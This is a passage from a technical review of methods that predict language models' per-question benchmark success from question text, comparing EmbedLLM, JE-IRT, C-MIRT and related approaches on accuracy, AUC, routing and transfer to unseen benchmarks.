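EmbedLLM matches multidimensional IRT closely because absorbing the weights w into u leaves an ordinary dot product. Zhuang and colleagues called the method "matrix factorization" in the first version of their paper. Unlike multidimensional IRT, EmbedLLM has no separate constant for each item, so it can represent a question that is hard for every model only through a component that all the model vectors share.

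#### JE-IRT

Yao and colleagues, who had found that a single ability fits the EmbedLLM data badly, designed JE-IRT (joint embedding item response theory) to keep an item's subject separate from its difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is:

p = σ(u·v/|v| − |v|)

Here |v| is the length of the item's vector, v. Dividing u·v by |v| gives the projection of the model's vector, u, onto v, which is how far u extends in the direction of v. The direction of v is meant to represent what the question is about, and its length is meant to represent how hard the question is.

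Suppose an item has v = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8). A model with u = (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 onto that direction. Subtracting the length gives a logit of 0.6, so its chance of success is 0.65. A second model with u = (1, 3) has a projection of 3.0 and a chance of 0.73. If we stretch v to length 3 without turning it, the chances fall to 0.40 and 0.50. If we instead turn v to (2, 0), keeping its length at 2, the chances become 0.73 and 0.27, so the first model is now more likely to succeed than the second.

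JE-IRT is mathematically a multidimensional IRT model in which every item's discrimination vector has length 1 and its difficulty equals |v|, so items can't differ in how sharply they separate models along their own direction. Yao and colleagues accept this restriction because the length of v would otherwise mix difficulty with discrimination, and nobody could interpret it as either.

The item map is a small two-layer neural network on top of a frozen text encoder. Yao and colleagues tried two encoders, ModernBERT-Large and the sentence transformer that Zhuang and colleagues had used. They also proved that items with similar vectors must get similar predictions. For the model with u = (3, 1), two items whose vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.98 can differ in predicted probability by at most 0.16. This guarantee applies to the vectors the network outputs, so two questions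 that read alike can still end up far apart.

One of their examples shows what the training adds. They calculated an "arithmetic" direction from three mathematics subjects in MMLU, then looked for questions in other subjects that lie close to it. With the raw sentence embeddings, the closest virology question asks how many human polyomaviruses are known, which has numbers as answer options but needs no arithmetic. After training, the closest virology question asks for the prevalence of a disease, given the population and the numbers of cases and deaths. The training data recorded which models solved which questions and had no labels for arithmetic, but this was apparently enough for the network to distinguish questions that contain numbers from questions that require a calculation.

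The directions match school subjects only loosely. When Yao and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into 57 clusters by direction, the most common subject in a cluster accounted for only 35% to 37% of its questions on average. Questions from one subject can require different skills, some of which can also be needed in other subjects.

### Accuracy on new questions from known benchmarks

Zhuang and colleagues tested EmbedLLM on questions it had not been trained on, drawn at random from the same ten benchmarks as the training questions. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% with 1,000 training questions to 73.3% with 5,000, but only to 74.1% with the full 29,000.

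They compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which has no latent vectors. To predict whether a model will solve a new question, kNN finds the training questions with the most similar embeddings and checks whether the model got most of them right. kNN's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 71.5% over the same range of training sizes.

Yao and colleagues added three simpler baselines, each of which predicts the most common outcome in some part of the training data.

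| Predictor | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Most common outcome in the whole table | 63.4% |
| Most common outcome for each model | 63.6% |
| Most common outcome for each benchmark | 71.1% |
| kNN on text embeddings | 71.5% |
| EmbedLLM | 74.1% |

JE-IRT passed EmbedLLM's 74.1% accuracy with 16-dimensional vectors when it used ModernBERT, and with about 64 dimensions when it used the sentence transformer. EmbedLLM's vectors had 252 dimensions in this comparison. JE-IRT's accuracy peaked at around 256 dimensions with both encoders, not far above EmbedLLM's. For ten randomly chosen models, its average accuracy was 74.7% with ModernBERT and 73.9% with the sentence transformer.

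The benchmark rule uses only the benchmark a question comes from, not the question itself or the model, yet it is 7.7 points more accurate than always predicting the same outcome. EmbedLLM adds another 3.0 points. kNN is only 0.4 points better than the benchmark rule, perhaps because a question's nearest neighbours usually come from its own benchmark.

Even the 3.0 points may overstate how much EmbedLLM learns about individual questions. Neither paper includes a stronger baseline that predicts each model's most common outcome on each benchmark. If most models fail most GPQA questions but a few strong ones pass more than half, this baseline would predict "correct" for the strong models and "wrong" for the others on every GPQA question. Some of EmbedLLM's advantage could come from recognizing which benchmark a question belongs to and predicting how each model usually does on it.

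ASDiv is an extreme case because the average model got only about 4% of its school arithmetic problems right. This is probably due to how the software marked the answers, since many of these models can solve harder problems in GSM8K. Predicting that every model will get every ASDiv question wrong is about 96% accurate, and an item map can make that prediction from the style of the questions alone.

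#### How pooling flatters a predictor

AUC has the same weakness as accuracy when researchers pool several benchmarks. Suppose every model scores 80% on one 100-question benchmark and 30% on another. A predictor that identifies only which benchmark a question comes from gives every cell in the first a probability of 0.8 and every cell in the second 0.3.

A predictor that always predicts "correct" on the first benchmark and "wrong" on the second has an accuracy of 80% on the first and 70% on the second. Its pooled accuracy is 75%, compared with 55% for predicting "correct" on both.

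For the AUC, take one model. It has 110 correct answers, 80 from the first benchmark and 30 from the second, and 90 wrong ones, 20 from the first and 70 from the second. That makes 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer:

- In 80 × 70 = 5,600 pairs, the correct answer is from the easier benchmark and the wrong one from the harder, so the correct answer has the higher score.
- In 30 × 20 = 600 pairs, it is the other way round.
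- In the remaining 3,700 pairs, both answers are from the same benchmark and have the same score. Each tie counts as half.

The pooled AUC is (5,600 + 1,850)/9,900, or 0.75. Within either benchmark, every pair is tied, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Both pooled figures look respectable even though the predictor doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones on the same test, or one model from another.

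#### How much difficulty the text reveals

Yao and colleagues tested whether the length of an item's vector in JE-IRT measures difficulty by using length alone to predict wrong answers. The AUC was between 0.73 and 0.77, depending on the encoder. When they sorted the questions into 20 groups by vector length, average accuracy fell almost steadily from the shortest vectors to the longest.

So longer vectors go with harder questions. But the calculation pooled all ten benchmarks, whose average scores differ widely, and the predictor in the invented example also reaches an AUC of 0.75 without using any information about individual questions. Calculating the AUC separately for each benchmark would show how well vector length identifies the hard questions within a benchmark.

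Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of what the text leaves out. They fitted several IRT models directly to the answers on the test questions to see how closely each could reproduce them. The Rasch model matched 81.1% of the answers. This is not a prediction, because the model was fitted to those same answers, but it had little room to overfit, since it estimates only one difficulty per question from 112 answers. Item maps reach 74% to 75% on the same kind of questions without using any answers to them. Most of the difference of six or seven points is probably difficulty that can be estimated from the answers but that the item map fails to find in the text.

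### Results within a single dataset

Truong and colleagues fitted and tested their local maps on one dataset at a time, which removes the easy gains from recognizing the benchmark. In nearly every dataset, amortized calibration closely matched ordinary calibration on both the training and the test data. This held for AUC and for several measures of how well the estimated abilities agree with average scores. The results were similar with embeddings from Mistral 7B instead of Llama.

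The agreement on abilities is weaker evidence than it appears. In the Rasch model, if all the language models have answered the same questions, the order of their estimated abilities is the order of their total scores, whatever the difficulties are. A map that predicted difficulty badly could still produce nearly the right abilities. The AUC is more informative, though it too is higher when the predictions reflect which models are strong. Overfitting is also a risk, because some datasets in this collection have fewer questions than the embedding has numbers. The smallest one that Shang and colleagues reuse has 436 questions.

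Truong and colleagues also used their difficulty map to train a question writer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a question of a requested difficulty, rewarding it when the map's estimate was close to the request. After training, they had it write 64 candidates per request and kept the closest match. The average error on test requests was 0.15 on the difficulty scale. This mostly measures agreement with the map, which could itself be wrong. A better check used real answers from 35 models to newly written AIR-Bench questions. For the eight models kept out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with those estimated from the original benchmark. This is encouraging, but eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

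#### Does the text help to rank models?

Shang and colleagues tested a multidimensional item map on 11 groups of items from the same collection, fitting each group separately. Their formula is:

p = σ(α + u·g(e))

The constant α is specific to the language model and sets its general level on that group of items. The item map g is a neural network. Each of five runs used 80% of the questions in a group for training and the other 20% for testing, so that every question was in the test set once.

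On model-ranking AUC, their method consistently beat both amortized calibration and a baseline that used each model's average score on the training questions. Those two can only rank the models in the same order on every question, so the result suggests that a question's text carries some information about which models will do unusually well on it.

But Shang and colleagues compare only the 90th percentile of the AUCs. A method whose rankings change from question to question may have more spread-out AUCs, so its 90th percentile could be higher even if its average were not.

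The comparison with lasso regression gave mixed results. Lasso fits a separate logistic regression for each language model, with the question's embedding as input and a penalty that sets many weights to zero. It uses the same text but no shared latent space. Sharing a space apparently matters little when each model has answered thousands of questions from one dataset. It helps more when a model has answered few questions, because the item map has already been fitted to the other models' answers.

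#### The same change in tests for students

Educational researchers have also tried replacing item codes with text. In *Just Read the Question*, Khan, Li and colleagues modified LENS, a neural network that predicts a student's answers from the student's other answers. Their version, Text-LENS, replaces the code that LENS uses to identify each question with an embedding of the question's text. They tested both models on answers from 4,641 real students to 214 mathematics questions, and on answers from simulated students to 200 questions written by GPT-4o. In both cases, they kept half the questions out of training.

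Text-LENS and LENS performed about equally well on questions seen in training. On new questions, AUC fell by 0.08 for Text-LENS and 0.12 for LENS with real students, and by 0.10 and 0.20 with simulated students. Using the text therefore prevented part of the loss, and a larger part in the simulation.

One condition isolated the effect of difficulty. The simulated students had five unrelated skills, and the network received only answers to questions that tested a different skill from the new question, so those answers gave no useful information about the student's ability on it. Text-LENS reached an AUC of about 0.58, while LENS did no better than chance. When Khan and colleagues shuffled the difficulties so that they no longer matched the text, Text-LENS also fell to chance, which confirms that it had been inferring difficulty from the wording.

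Still, 0.58 is low for such favourable data. GPT-4o had written each question to be easy, medium or hard, and the simulation used those labels as the true difficulties. The simulation's settings imply that a predictor that knew every label would have an AUC of about 0.73. Training on only 100 questions may explain some of the shortfall. Khan and colleagues point out that difficulty may be less clear in real questions than in questions written to a specified difficulty.

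### Adding a new model without refitting the map

Once researchers have fitted an item map, they can keep it fixed and estimate only a new language model's vector. This is a logistic regression, as it is with fixed item vectors, but the result also applies to questions that no model has answered.

Yao and colleagues tested this on ten of the 112 models. For each one, they trained JE-IRT on the other 111 and then fitted the left-out model's vector to a fraction of its answers. With 5% of the answers, the average accuracy on new questions was 73.9% with ModernBERT and 73.6% with the sentence transformer. With 10%, both versions were within half a percentage point of their accuracy when trained on all 112 models.

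Ten percent here is about 2,900 answers. With 1%, or about 290 answers, accuracy was 71.0% and 72.3%, close to the 71.1% that the benchmark rule reaches across all the models. An evaluator who has only a few hundred answers may therefore get little more from JE-IRT than from knowing which benchmark each question came from.

They also added six newer models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 3 12B, which had answered questions from eight of the ten benchmarks. This time the encoder made a large difference:

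| Share of the new model's answers used | ModernBERT | Sentence transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.2% | 73.5% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 74.1% |
| 40% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| 100% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

ModernBERT had been the better encoder for the older models. Its item map may have fitted their pattern of strengths too closely, though six models are too few to establish that. It is also hard to judge whether 75.4% is a good result, because there is no majority baseline for these six. Newer models probably get more questions right, so always guessing "correct" would be right more often for them than for the older models.

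EmbedLLM has no comparable procedure. Zhuang and colleagues list the need to retrain it for each new model as one of its limitations.

### Routing as a test of what the map knows

Routing means sending each question to the language model that seems most likely to answer it correctly. Companies use it to combine the strengths of several models or to save money. It is also a useful test of an item map, because the router has to predict which models can solve a given question, and an estimate of the question's difficulty alone doesn't help it choose between them.

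A router can be judged against two simple baselines. The first always chooses the model with the best overall score, so it uses only general strength. The second chooses the best model for each benchmark, so it also takes into account the kind of test. A router has to beat the second baseline to show that it uses information more specific than the kind of test.

Yao and colleagues ran this test with JE-IRT on the EmbedLLM questions. Using the single best model for every question gave 55.6% correct answers, and using the best model for each benchmark gave 62.0%. JE-IRT reached 64.3% with the sentence transformer and 65.2% with ModernBERT, without being told which benchmark a question came from. With about 3,000 test questions, a lead of two or three points is unlikely to be luck, but it is less clear that JE-IRT was matching models to individual questions. MMLU covers many subjects, so a router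 could beat the best model for each benchmark just by sending medical questions to one model and mathematics questions to another.

Zhuang and colleagues had obtained a slightly weaker result with EmbedLLM. Their router beat the single best model overall, but on each benchmark it only came close to that benchmark's best model.

#### A newer set of models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routers on 15 datasets and 20 models of about 7 billion parameters each. Using models of similar size makes general strength less useful and specialization more so. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how much routing can gain, summarizes the average scores, shown here beside those of Yao and colleagues:

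| How the model is chosen | EmbedLLM questions, 112 models | LLMRouterBench, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 55.6% | 68.0% |
| EmbedLLM | – | 71.2% |
| JE-IRT | 64.3–65.2% | – |
| Best model for each benchmark | 62.0% | 73.1% |
| A correct model whenever one exists | at least 97% | 91.6% |

The figure is 97% because the 112 models were unanimous on 2.7% of the test questions, and at least one model was right on each of the others.

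On the newer data, EmbedLLM and the other leading routers scored below the benchmark rule. The rule had an unfair advantage there, because Li and colleagues picked the best model for each dataset after seeing the test results. Still, they concluded that much of the gain from routing may come from telling broad fields apart, such as mathematics and programming.

On questions that at least one but no more than three of the 20 models solved, EmbedLLM chose a successful model 23.2% of the time. Choosing at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so EmbedLLM did only modestly better than chance. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 23 million parameters made no significant difference to EmbedLLM or two other routers, which suggests that a better description of the question's meaning would not improve these methods much.

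#### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same score

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. It tested 21 routing methods on five collections, including the EmbedLLM data, and tuned each on the same validation questions. On the EmbedLLM data, the best router reached 67.5%, kNN 67.2% and EmbedLLM 66.1%. kNN was among the top two methods on all five collections. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) had already found that a well-tuned kNN router often matches or beats more complex ones.

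EmbedLLM's 2.6-point lead over kNN in predicting correctness need not contradict this, because routing depends only on which model is ranked first. The correctness test counts predictions for all 112 models on every question, and a router would never choose most of those models.

Lu and colleagues also measured how well the routers ranked all the models. For each question, they took every pair of models in which one was right and the other wrong, and counted how often the router had given the right one a higher score. This measure, which they call concordance, is a model-ranking AUC pooled over questions, with more weight on questions that divide the models more evenly. On the EmbedLLM data, kNN scored 0.680, and 11 other routers scored between 0.676 and 0.686. A fixed ranking by overall strength would also score above 0.5, so matching models to questions can account for only part of the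 gap between 0.5 and 0.68.

The routers' choices suggest that this part is small. Lu and colleagues call a question in the EmbedLLM data hard if no more than 33 of the 112 models solved it. In another of the collections, the routers chose mostly the same models for hard questions as for the rest, favoring those with the best overall scores, even though the models that solved the hard questions were spread much more evenly. In the EmbedLLM data, hard questions were 43% of the total but accounted for 81% of the gap between the routers and a perfect choice of models.

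On the EmbedLLM data, pairs of leading routers chose different models for 16% to 53% of the questions, but their accuracies typically differed by about half a point. Each router solved some questions that the other missed, in nearly equal numbers.

The gap to a perfect choice of model exaggerates how much a better router could gain. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, and if 112 models guess among four options, some will almost certainly be right, but no router could know in advance which ones. Lu and colleagues checked for such luck on a collection with nine models by sampling ten answers to each question and using the majority mark. The score for a perfect choice fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Using the majority mark removes most of the randomness between runs, but not the luck of a model that always picks the same letter for no good reason, and luck matters more with 112 models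 than with nine.

To find out whether the routers just needed more training, Lu and colleagues increased the training set on the nine-model collection from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger text encoder, and trained the encoder along with the router rather than keeping it frozen. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers from 68.1% to 69.4%, still 13 points below a perfect choice of model for each question. kNN, given the larger dataset and encoder but no training of its own, also reached 69.4%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need part of a model's attempt at the question as input, because the question's wording alone may not show where that model will go wrong.

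## Predicting results on a benchmark left out of the training data

Item maps work fairly well on new questions from benchmarks they were trained on, but item 5 of the invented table comes from a law benchmark that no model has taken. When researchers test this case with a split by benchmark, accuracy usually falls, sometimes by a lot. The new questions may be unlike any training item, and the benchmark as a whole may be easier or harder than its questions suggest.

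### What the training items leave open

The training loss depends on an item map g only through its values at the embeddings of the training items. If a function h is zero at all of those embeddings, replacing g with g + h leaves the training predictions, and therefore the loss, unchanged. At any other embedding, h can take any value, and so can the predictions.

This can happen with the linear difficulty map b = w·e + b₀. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the second is 0 for every training item. The second weight is then always multiplied by 0 in training, so any value of it fits the training data equally well. Take a law question with e = (0.2, 0.9), and let the first weight be 1.5 and b₀ be 0.2. If the second weight is −0.5, the question's difficulty is 0.05 and a model with ability 1 has a 0.72 chance of solving it. If the second weight is 2, the difficulty is 2.3 and the chance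 is 0.21.

The fitting procedure still has to output some value for the second weight. A penalty on large weights sets it to 0, which gives a difficulty of 0.5 and a chance of 0.62. This guess is cautious, but it ignores the feature that makes the law question different. Neural networks have no single weight to set to 0, but training tends to produce smooth functions, so a new item gets a position close to those of the training items it resembles. This helps only if the training data contains similar items and similar text means similar demands.

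Thousands of real training questions vary at least slightly along almost every direction in the embedding space. But they may vary very little along some directions, and a weight estimated from such small variations is mostly noise. If the questions in a new benchmark vary a lot along one of those directions, the noise dominates the predictions.

The language models' vectors have the same problem. If no training item requires a certain ability, the training answers don't determine the corresponding entry of u for any model. Even with a perfect item map, we would then know that the law question requires the ability but not which models have it. Yao and colleagues point out that JE-IRT learns abilities from recorded answers, so it cannot reliably predict results that depend on abilities the training benchmarks don't test.

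### When the whole benchmark is harder

A predictor can also get the relative difficulty of a new benchmark's items right but misjudge how hard every item is. Suppose three models have abilities 1, 0 and −1, and the item map gives a question on the benchmark a difficulty of 0. The models' predicted chances of success are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. If every question on the benchmark is 2 units harder than the map predicts, the true chances are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05.

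The predicted order of the models is still right, so the model-ranking AUC does not change. The item-ranking AUC within the benchmark does not change either, since every item has moved by the same amount. But the predicted average score is 50% and the true average is about 15%, so the probabilities would badly mislead anyone using them to decide whether a model is good enough for a task.

Several things can shift a whole benchmark in this way:

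- **Answer format.** Writing out an answer is usually harder than recognizing it in a list.
- **Number of options.** Guessing gets 50% with two options and 25% with four. This helps weak models more than strong ones, so the shift is uneven, but the order of the models stays the same.
- **Grading.** Marking software, the probable cause of the very low scores on ASDiv, leaves no trace in the text of a question, so no item map could predict its effect from the text.

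The EmbedLLM data contain 36,054 questions but only ten benchmarks, so a map has only ten examples from which to learn how a benchmark's style relates to its overall level.

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) compared ways to estimate an AI system's accuracy on a benchmark, using 277 system-benchmark pairs. Guessing 50% every time had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20 points, and so did estimating from the system's results on other benchmarks. Adding the benchmark's general level, taken from other systems' answers, reduced the error to 14 points. That information is not available for a benchmark that no system has taken.

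A uniform shift is easy to correct because it is a single number for the whole benchmark. If a few models answer a few dozen of the new items, an evaluator can compare their average score with the average prediction and adjust all the predicted difficulties by the same amount. Errors in the order of the items are much harder to correct, since each item may need its own adjustment.

### EmbedLLM: positions from nine benchmarks, scores on the tenth

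Zhuang and colleagues tested whether a model's vector, learned from some benchmarks, contains information about its score on another. They trained EmbedLLM on nine of their ten benchmarks, then split the 112 models at random into two groups. They used one group to fit a linear regression from a model's vector to its score on the tenth benchmark, and used that regression to predict the other group's scores. They then used Kendall's tau to test whether the predicted and true rankings agreed more than chance would explain. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

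For seven benchmarks, the agreement was significant in at least 93 of the 100 splits. It was significant in only ten splits for GPQA, six for ASDiv and three for SocialQA. At the 5% significance level used, a useless predictor would reach significance in about five of the 100 splits, so the results for ASDiv and SocialQA are no better than chance.

This shows that a model's scores on other benchmarks often help predict its score on the target benchmark. The regression needs other models' scores on the target benchmark and never uses the text of its questions, so it does not predict from item features. Zhuang and colleagues point out that predicting an MMLU score this way avoids running about 14,000 questions, but this works only for later models, after enough others have answered all of them.

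A significant correlation is also easy to achieve. Ranking the models by overall strength would probably produce one on most of these benchmarks, and the counts do not show how many points the predictions were off by.

The three failures may have occurred because there was little real difference between the models' scores to predict. Zhuang and colleagues note that most of the models did similarly badly on SocialQA. Scores on ASDiv are also close together, near zero. On GPQA, many of these older models probably scored close to the 25% that guessing gives, so much of the difference between them would be luck.

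#### Which benchmarks help to predict which

Zhuang and colleagues then measured how much each benchmark contributes to predictions for the others. For every pair, they trained EmbedLLM once on all the benchmarks except the target, and again with the contributing benchmark also removed. The contribution is the resulting increase in the regression's squared error on the target, summed over 100 splits of the models.

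Including MMLU in the training data helped most, which makes sense because its 57 subjects overlap with many other tests. Including one mathematics benchmark also improved predictions on others. Including GSM8K reduced the total squared error on MathQA by 0.271, and including ASDiv reduced it by 0.103. Including MathQA reduced the error on ASDiv by 0.190.

Those totals cover 100 splits, so the largest is about 0.0027 per split, for scores between 0 and 1. If the typical error on MathQA had been 10 points without GSM8K, adding GSM8K would have lowered it to about 8.5. The figure for ASDiv is harder to interpret because the regression could not rank models on ASDiv even with MathQA included. The smaller squared error there may only mean that the predictions were less erratic.

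Adding other benchmarks made the predictions for GPQA worse. Zhuang and colleagues think this is because the ability to solve simpler questions does not transfer to very hard ones. But the predictions could also get worse if GPQA scores were mostly luck for these models, because more information about their abilities would only give the regression more ways to fit noise.

### JE-IRT: predicting the items themselves

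Yao and colleagues ran a test closer to the real problem. They trained JE-IRT on nine benchmarks and used it to predict which models would solve each question on the tenth, given the question's text. The training data included answers from all the models, but none to questions on the tenth benchmark. They compared its accuracy with that of JE-IRT trained on all ten benchmarks.

Prediction accuracy fell only slightly when MathQA or LogiQA was left out of the training data, but much more when PIQA or MMLU was. For GPQA, the drop was large with the sentence transformer and much smaller with ModernBERT, so whether predictions carry over to a new benchmark can depend on the text encoder.

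#### Measuring alignment

To explain these differences, Yao and colleagues checked whether the left-out benchmark's item vectors point in the same direction as those of the other benchmarks. They scaled every item vector to length 1, averaged the vectors of the left-out benchmark, averaged those of all the other benchmarks, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A cosine of 1 means the averages point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. The table shows the results beside the counts from the EmbedLLM regression.

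| Benchmark | Alignment, ModernBERT | Alignment, sentence transformer | EmbedLLM regression: significant splits out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 0.97 | 0.97 | 100 |
| MathQA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 100 |
| MedMCQA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.94 | 0.95 | 96 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 0.73 | 94 |
| SocialQA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3 |
| GPQA | 0.85 | 0.61 | 10 |
| PIQA | 0.71 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ASDiv | 0.41 | 0.60 | 6 |
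| GSM8K | 0.36 | 0.52 | 93 |

Accuracy tended to drop less on well-aligized benchmarks such as LogiQA and MathQA than on poorly aligned ones such as PIQA and GSM8K, but with only ten benchmarks, the pattern is rough. Yao and colleagues don't specify in the main text whether the vectors came from a fit that included the target benchmark's answers. If the fit did include those answers, nobody could calculate the alignment for a benchmark that no model has taken.

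MMLU is the clearest exception. With ModernBERT its alignment is 0.93, slightly above SocialQA's, yet leaving it out caused a large loss. The reason is that alignment is based on an average direction, which doesn't show how widely the questions spread. Suppose the other benchmarks point along (1, 0), and MMLU consists of two subjects with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0.6, 0), which also points along (1, 0), so the alignment is 1. But each subject is 53 degrees away from the training direction. Yao and colleagues found that MMLU's questions spread over a wide range of directions, many of which the other nine benchmarks hardly cover. Comparing each new question with its nearest training questions would avoid this problem.

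The table's last column shows that the regression ranked models on PIQA successfully in 98 of 100 splits, so their relative strength there can be predicted from their other results. JE-IRT still lost a lot of accuracy on PIQA, perhaps partly because of a shift in difficulty. PIQA questions have only two answer options, so even a model that guesses gets half of them right, and a predictor trained on harder formats would give probabilities that are too low. A uniform shift can greatly reduce accuracy by moving many probabilities across 0.5. Model-ranking and item-ranking AUCs for each left-out benchmark would show how much of the loss came from a shift and how much from misplaced items.

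### C-MIRT: eleven groups of items, each tested on the others

Shang and colleagues report both AUCs. They call their multidimensional item map the contextual multidimensional IRT model, or C-MIRT. Its formula is p = σ(α + u·g(e)), where α is the language model's general level.

Fitting C-MIRT takes two stages. The first ignores the text and estimates α, u and a free vector v for every training question, as in ordinary multidimensional IRT. It forces the v vectors to average zero, so that α captures the model's overall success rate, and uses a penalty to keep the model vectors u and question vectors v on similar scales. In the second stage, a neural network learns to predict each estimated v from the question's embedding by minimizing the squared distance between the predicted and estimated vectors.

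The two-stage design is simple, but it trains the network on the first stage's vectors instead of on the answers themselves. The first stage estimates those vectors from at most 135 answers per question, and the network is trained to reproduce any errors in them. Training also penalizes the network's errors equally in every direction, even though some directions affect the predictions more than others.

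Shang and colleagues used 11 groups of questions from HELM, which they call scenarios, each with 436 to 29,407 questions. The scenarios include MATH, WikiFact (a factual test) and bAbI (a set of simple reasoning tasks). In each of five runs, they tested each fitted model on held-out questions from its own scenario and from the ten others, giving 11 within-scenario and 110 cross-scenario results.

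Both AUCs were high within a scenario. C-MIRT ranked models better than amortized calibration did, but at ranking items it was competitive with amortized calibration and lasso regression in most scenarios.

A map trained on one scenario could often predict which models would do well on another, but it was poor at predicting which questions would be hard for them. Model-ranking AUC stayed fairly high for some pairs of scenarios and fell for others, with bAbI and WikiFact the most useful for training. Item-ranking AUC was much closer to 0.5.

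The map must be ranking the questions in the wrong order, because a uniform shift in difficulty would leave the item-ranking AUC unchanged. This is plausible, since what makes one factual question harder than another, such as an obscure subject, has little to do with what makes an algebra problem hard.

The success at ranking models is not good evidence that the item map transfers. In a cross-scenario test, α comes from the training scenario, and a model that is strong on one test tends to be strong on another, so C-MIRT could rank models fairly well even if g(e) were meaningless on the new questions. Comparing C-MIRT with α alone, or with each model's average score in the training scenario, would show whether the item map improves the ranking, but Shang and colleagues compare methods only within scenarios.

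Reusing α also carries over the difficulty of the training scenario. If a model solved 90% of the questions there, the predictions for that model on a much harder scenario still start from a logit of about 2.2. Neither AUC is affected by this error, and the paper reports no accuracy or calibration results for the cross-scenario case, so it gives no evidence that the probabilities are usable on a new benchmark.

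#### What the 90th percentile hides

All these AUCs are 90th percentiles, a favourable summary that flatters one measure more than the other.

WikiFact has answers from 63 models in this collection. On questions that six of them solved, the AUC of a predictor that gives random scores varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.125, so it would exceed 0.66 on a tenth of those questions. On questions that half the models solved, it would exceed about 0.59 equally often. A model-ranking AUC of 0.6 could therefore be due to chance.

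An item-ranking AUC uses many more answers than a model-ranking AUC. The WikiFact test set has about 4,750 questions per run, so random scores would produce AUCs with a 90th percentile below 0.53. Even with no skill on either task, the published summary would therefore look better for ranking models than for ranking items. This may explain some of the gap between the two measures in the cross-scenario results.

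Reporting the median would remove the problem, because random scores have a median of 0.5 on both measures. The median would also describe a typical question, which matters more to someone choosing a model than the best tenth of questions. If the 90th percentile is 0.8, the median could be 0.7, which would be useful, or it could be barely above 0.5.

Transfer may be easier between benchmarks on the same subject. *Beyond Scores* reaches AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for transfer between three mathematics benchmarks, using labels for the abilities each question requires. Two of the three are the mathematics parts of MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro, which reuses some MMLU questions, so the benchmarks are unusually similar.

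### Putting models in the space of the prompts

Kashani, Mendelson and Nemcovsky (2025), in *Representing LLMs in Prompt Semantic Task Space*, use the text embedding e directly as the item's vector, without a learned item map. They give each language model a vector u of the same length, either 384 or 768 numbers. A model's score on a question is u·e.

To find u, they code each recorded answer as 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, then choose the u that brings u·e as close as possible to those codes over all the training questions. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training. Once a new model has answered the training questions, adding it takes a single matrix multiplication.

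To deal with poor coverage, Kashani and colleagues discard the directions in which the training embeddings vary less than a threshold before solving for u. The vector u is then zero in those directions, so unusual features of a new question have no effect on the score instead of a random one. Raising the threshold improved predictions on unseen datasets until the method began discarding useful information.

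They tested it on the EmbedLLM data, with ten random choices of training and test questions. A second experiment used 92 versions of the older model FLAN-T5-large, each fine-tuned by other researchers on a different dataset. The predictors learned from those 92 datasets and then predicted results on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The table gives AUCs for embeddings of 768 numbers.

| Test questions | kNN | EmbedLLM | Kashani and colleagues |
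|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedLLM data, familiar datasets | 0.729 | 0.771 | 0.774 |
| EmbedLLM data, unseen datasets | 0.640 | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| BBH, no worked example in the prompt | 0.530 | 0.477 | 0.614 |
| BBH, one worked example in the prompt | 0.555 | 0.518 | 0.610 |

All three methods score about 0.08 lower on unseen datasets. There, Kashani and colleagues' method leads EmbedLLM by 0.013, but results varied by about 0.024 between trials. The lead may also be slightly inflated, because they chose the threshold for each setting based on how it affected the results and describe no separate validation data. The lead is much larger on BBH, mainly because the other two methods score close to chance.

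The unseen datasets may be more similar to the training data than they sound. The EmbedLLM data come from only ten benchmarks, but Kashani and colleagues count more than 80, probably because they treat parts of a benchmark, such as the 57 subjects in MMLU, as separate datasets. Predicting results on college physics after training on high-school physics is much easier than predicting results on MMLU after training on none of it.

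#### Right order, wrong level

The BBH predictions contained some information about the order but had the wrong level. Their AUC was above 0.6, but when the prompts had no worked example, only 38% of the method's right-or-wrong predictions were correct (44% with the smaller embeddings).

Predicting "wrong" for every question would have been more accurate. The published figures imply that all 92 models failed on about 58% of the BBH questions, so this rule would have been correct at least that often. The predictors had learned from datasets that included easier tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and most likely expected far too many correct answers.

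#### Choosing a model for an unfamiliar task

Kashani and colleagues also used the scores to pick a model for each question, and compared this with always using the model that had done best on the training questions. On familiar datasets, picking a model for each question raised the share of correct answers from 57.6% to 63.6%. On unseen datasets, it raised the share only from 58.9% to 59.2%. That difference is far smaller than the variation between trials.

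On BBH without a worked example, both approaches scored 24.9%, which suggests that the method chose the same model for practically every question. On unfamiliar datasets, the text of the question gave almost no help in choosing a model.

### Dataset descriptions and amortized calibration

Truong and colleagues add a description of the dataset to each question, giving the dataset's name, its year of publication and a phrase about its content. They write that this description provides the context their global item map needs to generalize to new datasets.

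None of the experiments they describe leaves a whole benchmark out of the training data. The experiments hide one model's result on one question, all results for a question, or all results for a model, but every dataset contributes some questions to the training data. Their finding that amortized calibration closely matches ordinary calibration therefore applies to new questions from datasets already represented in the training data.

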